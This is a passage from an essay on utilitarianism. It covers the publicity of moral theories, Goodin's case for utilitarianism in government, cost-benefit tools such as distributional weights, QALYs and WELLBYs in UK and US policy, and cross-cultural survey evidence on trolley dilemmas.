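Hooker's better argument is about blame. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), he points out that if we also judge blame and punishment by their results, the act with the best results may be one that other people should punish. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept this. They think if someone rightly breaks a useful rule in secret and the secret gets out, the public should sometimes react with hostility, because otherwise people will conclude that the rule no longer holds. By this reasoning, the general who spared the deserter acted rightly, and the army might also be right to disgrace him for it.

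They also doubt that blaming someone who follows the best method of deciding could do any good. Hooker (2016) builds on this in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*. If the best public rules settle whom people should blame, and an act has to be wrong before anyone deserves blame for it, the same rules probably also settle which acts are wrong.

The two sides mean different things by "wrong". De Lazari-Radek and Singer use it for any act that a person has decisive reason to avoid. Hooker objects that a woman who picks the flavour of sorbet she likes less has done something she had decisive reason to avoid, but nothing morally wrong. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) reply in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* that she has done wrong, though "not very wrong", because she has brought slightly less pleasure into the world. They think this sounds absurd only because people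 save moral criticism for more serious matters.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek gave way on one point. They had written that people's consciences should reproach them whenever they have done wrong. Hooker imagined lying paralysed on his deathbed and realising that he had mostly failed to maximise utility, when remorse could only make his last days worse. They agreed that he should think about something more pleasant.

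If "wrong" just means having less than the best results, Hooker has not shown that secret acts can't be right. But a public standard has to help people decide what they may demand of one another, and the verdict that the general acted rightly can't help them do that if it does good only while it stays secret.

### Which versions could a society publish?

A theory can be true even if nobody should teach it, and Eggleston, Parfit, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer make a good case for this. But their argument does not help utilitarianism as a public standard, because people can't justify their conduct to one another by a standard they have to hide.

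Some secrecy is compatible with an open standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a police operation against the mafia. The police can't announce the date, but they can announce that they carry out surprise raids. The general's pardon is different because more fathers would desert if the army published a rule that officers may quietly spare deserters who have small children. Publishing only the principle that officers should do the most good wouldn't help either. As Piper observes, people who know that someone is a utilitarian can work out when he will secretly break the rules.

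Act utilitarianism probably fails as a way to make everyday decisions if the loss of trust is as large as its critics expect. It certainly fails if only an elite knows the criterion. In a more promising version, everyone knows that well-being is the final test, but people mostly follow ordinary rules because they do better that way. Mill's secondary principles and Hare's two levels can both work like this. Cholbi calls such theories indirect and distinguishes them from esoteric ones because they don't require anyone to be ignorant of the criterion.

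Sidgwick's point about lying is still a problem for this version. People who know that a lie is right whenever it does more good may lose their reluctance to lie. Drivers know that traffic laws exist to prevent accidents. Many still wait at a red light on an empty road, but many also speed when they think it is safe. Whether people would stay honest more reliably than drivers obey traffic laws is a psychological question that argument alone can't settle.

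Publicity is less of a problem for rule utilitarianism, which evaluates rules by what happens when people generally accept them. If a rule would do harm once everyone knew it, that harm counts against the rule. But this guarantees only that the rules can be public, not the theory behind them. People might keep their promises more faithfully if they thought promises were sacred than if they knew promising was a useful practice. A rule utilitarian who wants the theory itself to be public must therefore hope that people can know what the rules are for and still respect them.

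Charitable giving shows how a utilitarian could be more open. Singer wrote in *One World* (2002, excerpted in the Pomona College handout *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*) that people ought to advocate a less demanding morality if advocating a very demanding one has worse results. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan suspects that this is why Singer settled on a public target of about 10 per cent. Singer has hardly hidden his views, since his arguments for giving much more have been in print since 1972. But Caplan's suspicion is natural, because anyone who knows that a campaigner approves of useful concealment may wonder whether the next figure she suggests is her real view.

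The campaigner could tell people that giving more is always better, that she asks everyone for 10 per cent, and that she chose this figure because a higher one would put people off. Singer and de Lazari-Radek cite field experiments by Jen Shang and Rachel Croson as evidence that presenting a demanding level of giving as the norm can deter donors and reduce the total. She would still be presenting 10 per cent as the norm, so her honesty would probably reduce donations very little.

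## Does it suit governments better than private persons?

Mill thought Bentham's philosophy could do little for an individual but could show a society how to manage "the merely business part of the social arrangements". Goodin argued in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995) that the theory is strongest in this public role. He thinks utilitarians spent the twentieth century defending it in its least plausible form, as a code of personal conduct.

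### Faults in a friend, virtues in an official

Goodin takes four common complaints about utilitarians and asks how each would sound if the person were a public official.

Utilitarianism is impersonal, which suits an official better than a parent. A father should feed his own children first, but an official in charge of disaster relief who does so is corrupt. Officials have friends, loyalties and prejudices like anyone else, but Goodin thinks they should "stow that baggage as best they can" when they go to work.

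Utilitarians are also calculating. It would hurt to learn that a friend had planned every kind gesture for its effect, but a minister who acts on impulse is dangerous. Goodin borrows an example from Hare, who thought the worst thing about the 1956 British and French invasion of Suez was that the two governments had acted so unthinkingly.

Utilitarians care only about results. Goodin leaves open whether keeping to a list of commandments whatever happens is a good way for a private person to live, but he thinks governments should not work that way. Officials sometimes have to "dirty their hands" by doing things for the public good that would be wrong for a private person.

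Finally, utilitarians value only what benefits someone. A person may give her life to an ideal that does nobody any good, but a government that forced such a sacrifice on its citizens would be perverse. Goodin says rulers have no right to wage holy wars for gods their subjects no longer believe in.

Goodin also thinks that the conditions of government push officials towards a safer kind of utilitarianism. Officials know how a policy will affect people on average, but not how it will affect each person. A transport minister can be confident that compulsory seat belts will prevent more deaths than they cause, but she can't know which few drivers will die because a belt trapped them in a burning car. She therefore has to choose a general rule. General rules also let people plan their lives, and they cost less to enforce because people can learn them and apply them to themselves.

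Goodin answers the objections about sacrifice and injustice on this basis. A government can make everyone contribute to foreign aid, so no conscientious person has to make up for all the others. A policy of framing innocent people would do more harm than good, because it would become known. It would frighten everyone and deter fewer criminals, since staying innocent would offer less protection from punishment.

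He calls his view "government house utilitarianism", but he doesn't want the secrecy that Williams and Sen had in mind when they used the name. An official may be able to hide one exception to a rule, but a habit of making such exceptions is much harder to hide and would do far more damage if discovered.

### The duties of the job

This argument depends on what officials know and what tools they have. Goodin (1998), in *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility*, adds an argument based on the responsibilities they have accepted. He argues that people in public roles, including voters as well as civil servants, have a responsibility to serve the public as a whole. He dislikes the question, familiar from American presidential debates, of whether voters are better off than they were four years ago, because it invites each of them to vote as a private customer.

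Roles have limits. Goodin allows civil servants to go home, sleep and play with their children, and a utilitarian can accept this too.

The argument from roles explains very well why a minister should ignore her brother's business interests, but it is less helpful in explaining what serving the public involves. Goodin quotes an American code of ethics that calls public office "a public trust", and notes that this recalls the law of trusts. A trustee who looks after money for three sisters must not favour the one he likes best, but he also may not give one sister's share to the other two because they would enjoy it more. An official who thinks of herself as a trustee could reasonably refuse to add up well-being across citizens in that way.

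### Impartial concern without adding up

The same difficulty affects the four official virtues. A minister who has no favourites, thinks carefully, judges policies by their results and cares only about benefits to people might have to choose between well-being scores of 9, 9, 2 and 6, 6, 6. She would choose the first if she were a utilitarian and the second if she were a strong prioritarian. Nothing in Goodin's list favours either choice.

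Goodin's argument does not clearly rule out deontologists either. A judge who enforces a contract against her own friend is impartial without maximising anything. Ross thought that doing good was a duty, and he could agree that a minister who never asks about results is a bad minister. To show that officials should consider *only* results, Goodin would need to show that Ross's other duties have no place in government. The problems with mindless rule-following don't show that.

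A reviewer for the Independent Institute, himself a utilitarian, complained that Goodin applies the theory without showing why sound policy arguments must rest on it. This seems right, since some of Goodin's own policy arguments do not require anyone to calculate total utility and would also appeal to people who reject the theory. He favours an unconditional basic income partly because it would keep working as economic conditions changed, and he would have supported unilateral nuclear disarmament during the Cold War because it changed whether the worst outcomes were possible.

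He does cite American evidence that income support reduced the supply of labour by 4.8 per cent and poverty by 75 per cent. He thinks that listing and weighing these effects is obviously the right method, but that whether the fall in poverty justifies the fall in labour depends on how much weight each gets. A critic of utilitarianism could accept both points.

Goodin makes the familiar argument that spreading money fairly evenly usually produces the greatest total utility. Utilitarians and their rivals will therefore often recommend similar taxes and benefits. This makes the choice of theory less urgent for a finance ministry, but it does not show that utilitarianism is right.

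### Officials have police and prisons

The idea that officials must dirty their hands can also be challenged on the grounds that firm limits may matter more for officials than for anyone else. A private person who miscalculates usually harms a few people, but a government can imprison thousands, and the people it governs can't easily leave.

Goodin accepts part of this. He would rather rely on external checks than on conscience to stop officials from selling state secrets, because sooner or later some official will need money for a compelling private reason. A utilitarian can support courts, auditors and bills of rights on the same grounds.

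His argument that injustice frightens everybody is weaker, because it works only if anybody might be the next victim. In 1942 the United States government began to intern about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. A farmer of German or Irish descent who read about it had little reason to think he would be next. If a government openly picks on an unpopular minority, the majority may feel safer.

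A utilitarian can still condemn the internment because of what it did to the people interned. A federal commission concluded in the 1980s that military necessity had not justified it, so there was no real gain to offset their losses. The officials of 1942 believed it was justified, and their error is a good utilitarian reason not to let officials make such decisions. A constitution that forbids them to detain citizens because of their ancestry will probably produce better results than one that requires them to weigh the gains and losses.

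This still leaves a disagreement about emergencies. A deontologist may want the prohibition to hold even when breaking it really would do more good overall, while Goodin would allow an exceptional breach if the gain were very large. He suggests that officials might do best to announce the breach and explain why the case is exceptional. That is better than Sidgwick's secrecy, but it would give little comfort to the people harmed by the breach.

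### Citizens who disagree about what makes life good

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls objected to any state founded on what he called a comprehensive doctrine, a view about what is valuable in life as a whole. Where people are free to think for themselves, reasonable people end up with different religions and philosophies, so a state could keep them all united behind one only by force. Rawls applied this to utilitarianism and Kant's philosophy as well as to religion. He concluded that on fundamental political questions, a government must offer reasons that citizens can accept without adopting somebody else's view of life.

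A nun might accept that the government should care about her health, but she is much less likely to accept that her vocation matters only because it improves her own or somebody else's well-being.

Goodin's version of the theory partly answers this problem. He wants governments to promote what he calls welfare interests, which are resources and capacities, such as health, food and income, that are useful to people whatever they want to do with their lives. These interests are fairly standard, at least within one society, whereas pleasures and tastes vary enormously. Rawls's theory uses a similar list of all-purpose goods. The list doesn't remove the disagreement, though, because somebody still has to decide how to weigh health against income. The nun has little use for extra income, and an ambitious young businessman may gladly risk his health to get rich.

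Another approach is to count whatever citizens value. Manski (2025) says in *What is the general Welfare?* that economists usually assume people care only about their own consumption and the like, but that a person's utility can also reflect her views about justice or equality. He wants economists to include such views in their social welfare functions, the formulas that turn everyone's well-being into one ranking of policies. The government would then add up its citizens' values instead of imposing its own.

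Manski acknowledges that some people want more inequality or favour discrimination. If officials count these wishes, a majority's desire to keep a minority out of good schools becomes a reason to keep them out. If officials exclude these wishes, they need a moral standard for choosing which ones to exclude, and citizens will disagree about that too. A person's belief that certain rights should never be outweighed also enters the formula as one more preference, which other people's preferences can outweigh.

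Rawls suggested that utilitarians might support liberal political principles as a workable approximation to what their theory requires, given how little anyone knows about the effects of institutions. They could then argue about the constitution without mentioning their theory, and discuss religious freedom in terms the nun accepts. His restriction on appealing to such theories applied mainly to constitutional essentials and basic justice. It matters much less when a government is choosing between two bypasses, where most citizens already expect to hear about journey times, accidents and noise.

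### Can anyone compare two people's well-being?

Even a bypass helps some people and harms others, so an official has to weigh the gains against the losses. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons thought such comparisons were impossible, because "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". In the 1930s Lionel Robbins told a story about a high-caste Brahmin who heard about Bentham's theory and answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathise with the Brahmin, but he thought that no observation could prove him wrong, and that an economist who treats everyone as equally capable of happiness is making an ethical assumption rather than reporting a scientific finding.

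Without such comparisons, economists can call a policy an improvement if at least one person gains and nobody loses. Hardly any real policy passes that test. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker one: a policy passes if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. Manski, following the economist Anthony Atkinson, treats this as a way of avoiding the question. He also notes that Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that adding one person's utility to another's seemed to make no sense, but by 1978 was prepared to accept the utilitarian approach for the sake of argument.

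Goodin objects that if nobody can know what another person feels, nobody can know what another person means either, yet people hold conversations. They do this by assuming that others are much like themselves, and Goodin thinks officials may do the same. He adds that officials are comparing interests in food and health, so they don't need to know what each person feels.

This answers Robbins only in part. A doctor can establish that one patient is in worse health than another, but somebody still has to judge how much a given improvement matters to each. Robbins could also agree that people ought to be treated as equals, since he denied only that economists had discovered that people were equal.

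In practice, a rough comparison is often enough. In the choice between 9, 9, 2 and 6, 6, 6, a utilitarian prefers the first unless one of the third person's points is really worth more than 1.5 of the other two's. A minister who can't measure well-being exactly may still be confident when the difference is large, as when a policy saves a village from floods but makes the drive to work slightly longer. When the difference is small, a utilitarian should admit that she doesn't know which policy is better.

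### What a rich person would pay

Governments mostly use cost-benefit analysis and seldom try to measure well-being directly. Wolff, in *Making the World Safe for Utilitarianism*, breaks the analysis down into four steps. Officials list the costs and benefits of each option, quantify them, convert the quantities into a single currency (usually money) and choose the option with the greatest net benefit. When something has no market price, they estimate what people would be willing to pay for it. Wolff calls the pure form of cost-benefit analysis "consequentialism of money".

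Suppose a council can afford one of two projects that cost the same. One would benefit Richard, who would pay up to £300 for it. The other would benefit Paula, who would pay up to £100. Cost-benefit analysis favours Richard's project. But Paula's offer is lower because she has less money. Her income is £15,000 and his is £60,000, so her £100 is 0.67 per cent of her income and his £300 is 0.5 per cent of his. If an extra pound does more good for a poorer person, as almost everyone believes, Paula may well gain more from her project than Richard would from his.

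Distributional weights are meant to correct this. The UK government's guide to assessing policies, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), gives a formula for them:

Weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

Officials first adjust incomes for household size and make-up. The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. If the national median is £30,000 and Richard's and Paula's incomes are typical of their groups, Paula's weight is 2.46 and Richard's is 0.41. The table shows how the result depends on the exponent.

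| Exponent | Richard's £300 counts as | Paula's £100 counts as | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | £300 | £100 | Richard's |
| 1.0 | £150 | £200 | Paula's |
| 1.3 | £122 | £246 | Paula's |
| 1.5 | £106 | £283 | Paula's |

The answer changes at an exponent of about 0.8. Published estimates for Britain are higher than this. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites one study that found 1.3 and another that found 1.5. It assumes 1.0 itself, for the purpose of comparing present costs with future benefits, which sits awkwardly beside the 1.3 in the main guide because both numbers measure the same thing. (The update list on HM Treasury's Green Book page shows a change to the approach to discounting in October 2026.)

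These weights bring cost-benefit analysis closer to utilitarianism. Wolff points out that giving the badly off any further weight would turn it into prioritarianism. The weights correct only for income, so Paula gets the same weight whether she has a disability that raises her living costs or is a student with wealthy parents.

A respectable argument supports ignoring the weights and building Richard's project anyway. If he then gave Paula £200, he would still be £100 ahead, and she would have twice what her own project was worth to her. On this view, governments should choose the projects with the largest money benefits and use taxes to share the proceeds. That is a good plan if somebody actually pays Paula. In the Kaldor and Hicks test the payment is only hypothetical, so a project can pass even if she receives nothing.

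### Pricing safety, health and satisfaction

Officials have to put a price on safety whenever they decide how much to spend on it. Suppose a crash barrier would reduce the risk of death by one in 100,000 for each of 100,000 drivers, and each driver would pay £20 for this. On average, the barrier would prevent one death, for which the drivers would together pay £2 million. The Treasury calls this kind of figure the value of a prevented fatality and insists that it is not the value of a life. When Wolff wrote, the official figure was a little over £1 million.

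The Treasury bases these values on averages from representative samples of the population. This matters to utilitarians because a barrier then counts for as much on a road through a poor town as through a rich one. If the values were based on what each town's own residents would pay, the rich town would get more barriers.

For medical treatments, the usual measure is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in poorer health counts as some fraction of that. If a treatment costs £60,000 and gives a patient four more years at 0.75, it produces three QALYs at £20,000 each. The measure covers only health, but it follows the utilitarian rule of equal weight by counting a gain equally whoever gets it.

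It also has a consequence many people find unfair. Suppose two patients could each gain ten years of life, but one has a permanent disability that puts her score at 0.7. Saving her produces seven QALYs, and saving the other patient produces ten. A utilitarian can object that the score is probably wrong, since it often rests on how people without a disability imagine life with one. But if the score were accurate and the patients were otherwise alike, the utilitarian would have to give priority to the patient without the disability.

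Life-satisfaction surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, rather than what they would pay for something. Researchers then look for statistical links between the answers and things such as unemployment, volunteering or nearby parks. The British government uses a unit called the WELLBY, which is a change of one point on this scale for one person for one year. According to HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction*, the official guidance values it at £13,000, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The £10,000 figure comes from the value of a QALY, and the £16,000 figure from research on how income affects life satisfaction.

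If Paula's project would raise her life satisfaction by 0.04 points for a year and Richard's would raise his by 0.02, her benefit would be worth £520 and his £260. Richard's higher salary no longer increases the value placed on his benefit. This is probably as close as any government has come to Bentham's idea of adding up happiness.

Robbins's problem of comparing different people's happiness comes back in the survey. If Paula is harder to please than Richard, she may be happier than he is when both answer 7. Nobody knows whether a move from 3 to 4 is as large as a move from 8 to 9. People who have long lived with hardship may also come to report more satisfaction than an outsider would expect. If they have really become happier, a utilitarian of Bentham's kind should accept the higher score, but if they have merely lowered their standards, the survey understates what they lack. Averaging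 over thousands of people reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it doesn't help if a whole group uses the scale differently.

### What governments do now

UK government departments must follow the Treasury's Green Book when they propose significant public spending. It tells officials to estimate the "social value" of each option, which includes everything that affects people's well-being, and to express it in pounds where they can. This approach resembles utilitarianism but departs from it in several ways.

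Ministers set the objectives first, and an option that fails to meet them can't count as value for money, however much well-being it would produce. Officials may not use the summary figures to compare proposals with different objectives, so the figures might help a minister choose between two ways of improving a railway, but not decide whether the money would do more good in nurseries. Social value is also limited to value to residents of the United Kingdom, whereas a utilitarian would count everyone.

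The Treasury does not want officials to decide by arithmetic alone, either. They must not reject a proposal just because its ratio of benefits to costs is below some threshold, and a ratio of less than one may still be acceptable if the proposal has important benefits that nobody can price. They have to make a "balanced judgement" that also covers risk, the effect on public finances and who gains or loses. When they use distributional weights, they must show the unweighted figures as well. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed the 2026 edition partly because it encourages officials more strongly to use the weights where they are relevant.

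In 2021 the Treasury published separate guidance on life satisfaction, *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal supplementary Green Book guidance*. Its introduction says the purpose is to explain where, when and how evidence on well-being "may contribute" to an appraisal. In June 2026 a member of Parliament asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the guidance. She replied that the new Green Book reaffirmed the importance of considering well-being (Westminster Brief, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

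American practice has changed more sharply. Federal agencies assess major regulations under Circular A-4, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in 2003. That version told agencies to describe who gains and who loses separately from the main totals. In November 2023 the Biden administration revised it to let agencies weight benefits by income, and suggested an exponent of 1.4, which would favour Paula's project. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to withdraw the revision and restore the 2003 text. Official advice on whether a dollar matters more to a poor person had changed twice in little more than a year, although the evidence had hardly changed.

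The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. For many years it generally recommended treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), and in December 2025 the government announced that the range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000. The reason for the threshold is utilitarian. The health service has a limited budget, so if it pays too much for one patient's treatment, other, unidentified patients lose more health than that patient gains. But since 2022 NICE has also multiplied health gains for the most severely ill by up to 1.7, so it does not simply aim for the greatest total health.

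### When the sums are safe

Wolff describes maximising methods as "very powerful but also very dangerous", and compares them to a technology that people should use only under safe conditions. He gives the example of a weekly choice between £100 for certain and an even chance of £300 or nothing. A cautious person who faced this choice only once might take the £100. Over a year, however, the cautious choice brings in £5,200 and the gamble about £7,800, so even someone who mainly wants to avoid doing badly should gamble every week. In the same way, people who care most about the worst off could accept a policy of maximising total benefits if everybody wins more than they lose in the long run.

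Wolff thinks that this works under four conditions:

1. Similar decisions come up regularly.
2. Nobody suffers a loss from which it is very difficult or impossible to recover.
3. The odds are true, so that no group keeps losing.
4. Officials can compare the gains and losses well enough to make the decision.

When the conditions hold, a person's gains from some policies outweigh her own losses from others, and Rawls's complaint about the separateness of persons loses its force. Hanging an innocent man to calm a mob fails the first three conditions. The hanging is a single event, he can't recover from it, and the authorities usually choose him because he belongs to a group that people already suspect.

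Gambling policy is a more ordinary case. Liberal rules may benefit the economy, but some gamblers lose their families or kill themselves. Wolff found estimates of the annual cost of one problem gambler that ranged from £373 to £35,300, all supported by detailed calculations. He suspects that people mostly use such figures to support policies they favour for other reasons. Goodin warns against too much confidence in such calculations, because the cost-effectiveness methods that helped the Kennedy administration reform the US Defense Department later had disastrous consequences in Vietnam.

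The condition about true odds is probably the hardest to meet. Wolff observes that people who are disadvantaged in one respect are often disadvantaged in others. Unweighted cost-benefit analysis can make this worse. If the council bases every decision on what people would pay, Richard will usually win, year after year. Wolff is wary of using weights everywhere, because when the odds are true, weights can block risks that would benefit everyone over time, including the poor. But unweighted willingness to pay shifts the odds in favour of people with money, so the weights seem necessary until something else corrects this.

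He defends the methods mainly because he finds the alternatives worse. An official who tried to protect the worst off in every decision would never bid for the Olympics or take any other risk that might leave them slightly poorer, and over the years the worst off could end up with less. Public deliberation may suit a large constitutional question or a local traffic scheme, but citizens can't debate thousands of routine spending decisions. Leaving those decisions to officials' judgement makes prejudice and favouritism hard to detect. A published calculation at least lets a critic see that somebody has valued a problem gambler at £373 and ask why.

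Wolff suggests two waves of policy. The government would first use cost-benefit analysis to choose projects, then make sure that people who are already badly off do not suffer lasting losses as a result. He was astonished to find a similar proposal in Bentham, who recommended bringing the printing press to Tripoli and Greece but warned that it should not put the existing scribes out of work unless somebody found them equally good jobs. A utilitarian also has reason to agree, since the scribes would feel the loss very heavily and preventing it would cost relatively little.

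## How do people judge sacrificing one person to save several?

Any government that judges policies by total well-being will sometimes let a few people lose so that many can gain. Psychologists have mostly used sacrificial dilemmas to study how people feel about such trades. These are made-up cases in which harming one person would save several. Most of the evidence comes from the trolley cases that Foot and Thomson used to test philosophical principles.

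### Three trolley cases

In Thomson's Switch case, a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. In her Loop version, the side track curves back towards the five, so the trolley has to hit the one person to stop. In Footbridge, the bystander is on a bridge over the track beside a large man, and can stop the trolley only by pushing him in front of it.

The death is a side effect in Switch but a means of saving the others in Loop and Footbridge, where the victim's body has to stop the trolley. Footbridge is also the only case in which the bystander uses personal force, meaning he pushes the victim with his own muscles.

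In each case, acting kills one person and saves five. A utilitarian who takes the stories at face value should therefore act in all three, while someone who thinks killing is always wrong should act in none.

For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues put the three cases on Moral Machine, a website they had built to study the ethics of self-driving cars. Visitors saw all three in random order, with pictures of the two possible outcomes and the question "What should the man in blue do?" Between June 2017 and March 2019, 70,000 people answered.

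| Case | Is the death a means? | Does it take personal force? | Average share choosing the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | 81% |
| Loop | Yes | No | 72% |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 51% |

The order was the same in all 42 countries. Because each visitor answered all three questions, the averages also mean that at least 30 per cent of people in a typical country chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch but not in Footbridge.

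Support fell by only 9 points between Switch and Loop, and by another 21 between Loop and Footbridge. Fairly few people seem to have objected to using someone as a means until the bystander also had to push him. But the comparison is imperfect, because many people find it hard to say whether the bystander in Loop intends the death or only foresees it.

The visitors were not typical of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 who filled in an optional survey, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had been to college. More than a third were all three. Respondents also leaned left and were not very religious. The order of the cases is probably more reliable than the percentages, because an earlier survey cited by Awad and colleagues found the same order in random samples of 1,000 people in the United States, China and Russia.

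A recent Japanese survey used a sample closer to ordinary adults. *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas* (Nonami, Ohtomo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,135 people, with an average age of 47, from a research company's panel. Asked whether the sacrifice was ethically right or wrong, 50.7 per cent called it right in Switch and 21.0 per cent in Footbridge. Both figures are about 30 points below the Moral Machine averages, but the gap between the two cases is almost exactly the same. Moral Machine visitors from Japan were also among the least willing in Asia to sacrifice anyone, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the country, the age of the sample or the wording.

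Nonami and colleagues also found people more willing to sacrifice a stranger when they themselves were among the five. This is easy to understand, but it isn't impartial. (The stories differed in other ways too. In one of them, the person who had to decide could escape a murderous clan only by stabbing a hiker with a sword.)

### Does culture change the answer?

The cases ranked in the same order in every country, but people in some countries were much more willing to sacrifice one person than people in others. According to The Irish Times' *Would you kill one person to save five?*, 61 per cent of the American visitors to Moral Machine endorsed the Footbridge sacrifice, compared with 56 per cent of the Irish and 32 per cent of the Chinese. But comparing the United States with China exaggerates the difference between West and East, because the Americans were among the most willing in the West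 and the Chinese among the least willing in the East.

Awad and colleagues suspected that relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can make new friends and leave old ones behind, might explain some of this. Approving of a sacrifice can make a person look untrustworthy. People have more to lose from that where mobility is low, because they depend on the same few relationships for life. They might keep their approval to themselves, or never come to approve.

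Researchers had measured relational mobility in 23 of the countries, and the results fitted this explanation. The correlation between mobility and willingness to sacrifice was 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation remained after the researchers allowed for national income, religiosity and individualism. But most of the pattern came from a few Asian countries, which is weak evidence for a general law. The explanation also assumes that approving of sacrifice damages a person's reputation in Asia, and experiments had shown this only in Western countries.

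Another international project studied which features of the cases affect people's judgements. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) tested 27,502 participants in 45 countries, repeating experiments that Greene had carried out in the United States. Each participant read one of six trolley stories, followed by a matching story about a speedboat. They said whether the act was morally acceptable, then rated it from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). The researchers analysed only the ratings, so their results are differences in points, not percentages of people who said yes.

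One story helps separate the two features. A man stands on the footbridge over a trap door, and a bystander named Joe can drop him into the trolley's path by pressing a switch. The man's death is a means of saving the others, as in Footbridge, but Joe doesn't have to push him. In another version, Joe pushes him off with a pole. The table shows how far the average rating fell with each change.

| Change to the story | Eastern countries | Southern countries | Western countries |
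|---|---|---|---|
| From Switch to the trap door (the death becomes a means) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From the trap door to the pole (Joe uses personal force) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The groupings come from earlier research on moral preferences and do not always match geography. For example, France is in the Southern group and Brazil is in the Western group. Each change lowered the ratings in all three groups.

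Greene had also found that people object more to each feature when the other is present. To test this, Bago and colleagues included a story in which Joe knocks a man off a narrow bridge while running across it to reach a switch. Joe uses force, but the death is a side effect rather than a means. In Western countries, people objected to force much more when the death was also a means. Together, the two features lowered the trolley ratings by about 1.2 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The evidence from Eastern and Southern countries was inconclusive.

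The researchers may have excluded too many participants. They left 80.6 per cent out of the main analysis, mostly for failing an attention check or already knowing about such dilemmas. When they put back the people who knew the dilemmas, the combined effect appeared clearly in the Southern countries, and when they excluded nobody, it also appeared in the Eastern ones. But it appeared only for the trolley, not for the speedboat.

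The researchers had expected people in collectivist countries, where the group matters more than the individual, to be less willing to sacrifice one person for several, but they found no evidence of this. The result is compatible with the finding about relational mobility, which is a different feature of a society, but it is a reason not to explain the differences between countries by simply contrasting an individualist West with a collectivist East.

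About two-thirds of these participants were women, while most Moral Machine visitors were men, so the agreement between the two projects is unlikely to reflect the views of only one sex. But the participants' average age was 26, and most were educated and had internet access, so older and poorer people are largely missing from both projects.

### Are younger generations more willing?

The shortage of older people matters because they answer differently. Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018), in *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?*, found that the older people were, the less they approved of sacrificing one person to save several. Either people come to approve less as they age, or those born earlier always approved less.

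To find out which, the researchers asked a group of people to judge several dilemmas again after eight years. Overall, their answers had not changed. The researchers also compared people of the same age at different dates, and the more recent sample approved of sacrifice more often. These results suggest a difference between generations. If everyone's opinions had been shifting, the people questioned twice would probably have changed their answers too, unless the effect of growing older had cancelled out the shift.

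Awad and colleagues cite this research as showing that roughly 45 to 60 per cent of people born after 1990 accept the sacrifice in dilemmas like Footbridge. Their own figure of 51 per cent is in that range, as one might expect from such young volunteers. A sample with more older people would presumably give a lower figure. In PhilPeople's 2020 survey, only 22 per cent of professional philosophers favoured the push.

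*Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* reports an even larger gap. When participants decided alone in a trolley dilemma, 77.4 per cent of the adolescents chose to act, compared with 45.5 per cent of the adults. When they decided in groups, the figures were 84.6 and 35.5 per cent. Because the study compared the age groups at one time, it can't show whether the adolescents' judgments will change as they get older.

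### Acceptable, but not required

Most trolley surveys ask whether the bystander *may* act. An act utilitarian thinks he *must*, because five deaths are worse than one. In *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, Sheskin and Baumard (2016) ran five online experiments in the United States to test whether people think he must act or only that he may. They recruited 100 new participants for each experiment and randomly assigned them to one of two versions of a story about John, who stands beside a railway switch.

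| Experiment | What John could do | Question | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn the trolley from five people to one | Is it acceptable? | 70% |
| 1 | The same | Is it required? | 36% |
| 2 | The same | Is it required? | 36% |
| 2 | Turn it from five people to an empty track | Is it required? | 92% |
| 3 | Turn it from five people to one | Is it acceptable? | 72% |
| 3 | Turn it from one person to another | Is it acceptable? | 28% |
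| 4 | The same | Is it acceptable? | 22% |
| 4 | Turn it from one painting to another | Is it acceptable? | 60% |
| 5 | Turn it from one person to five | Is it acceptable? | 18% |
| 5 | The same | Is it required? | 14% |

Only about fifty people answered each version, so a figure near 50 per cent could easily be 13 points too high or too low. Some participants also seem to have misread the story, since 14 per cent said John was morally required to kill five people instead of one. The main differences are much too large for either problem to explain.

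Nearly all the participants said John must save five people when doing so would leave nobody worse off, so they accepted that morality can require things. When saving the five meant killing one, only about a third still thought he had to do it. A scalar utilitarian could agree with the majority that he didn't have to, since she calls no act a duty. An act utilitarian would have to disagree, though she might suspect that some people said "not required" because they would not want to blame a man who froze.

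Trading one life for another is an even simpler test. If only the total matters, John may do as he likes, because one person dies either way. Most participants said he may not turn the trolley. A utilitarian could answer that people who interfere for no benefit spread fear and sometimes make mistakes, so the two choices are not quite equal. The experiment with paintings was meant to test whether people simply dislike pointless interference, and participants objected far less to swapping paintings than to swapping lives. But interfering with lives would also frighten people more than interfering with art, so a utilitarian can still explain the difference, though not very naturally.

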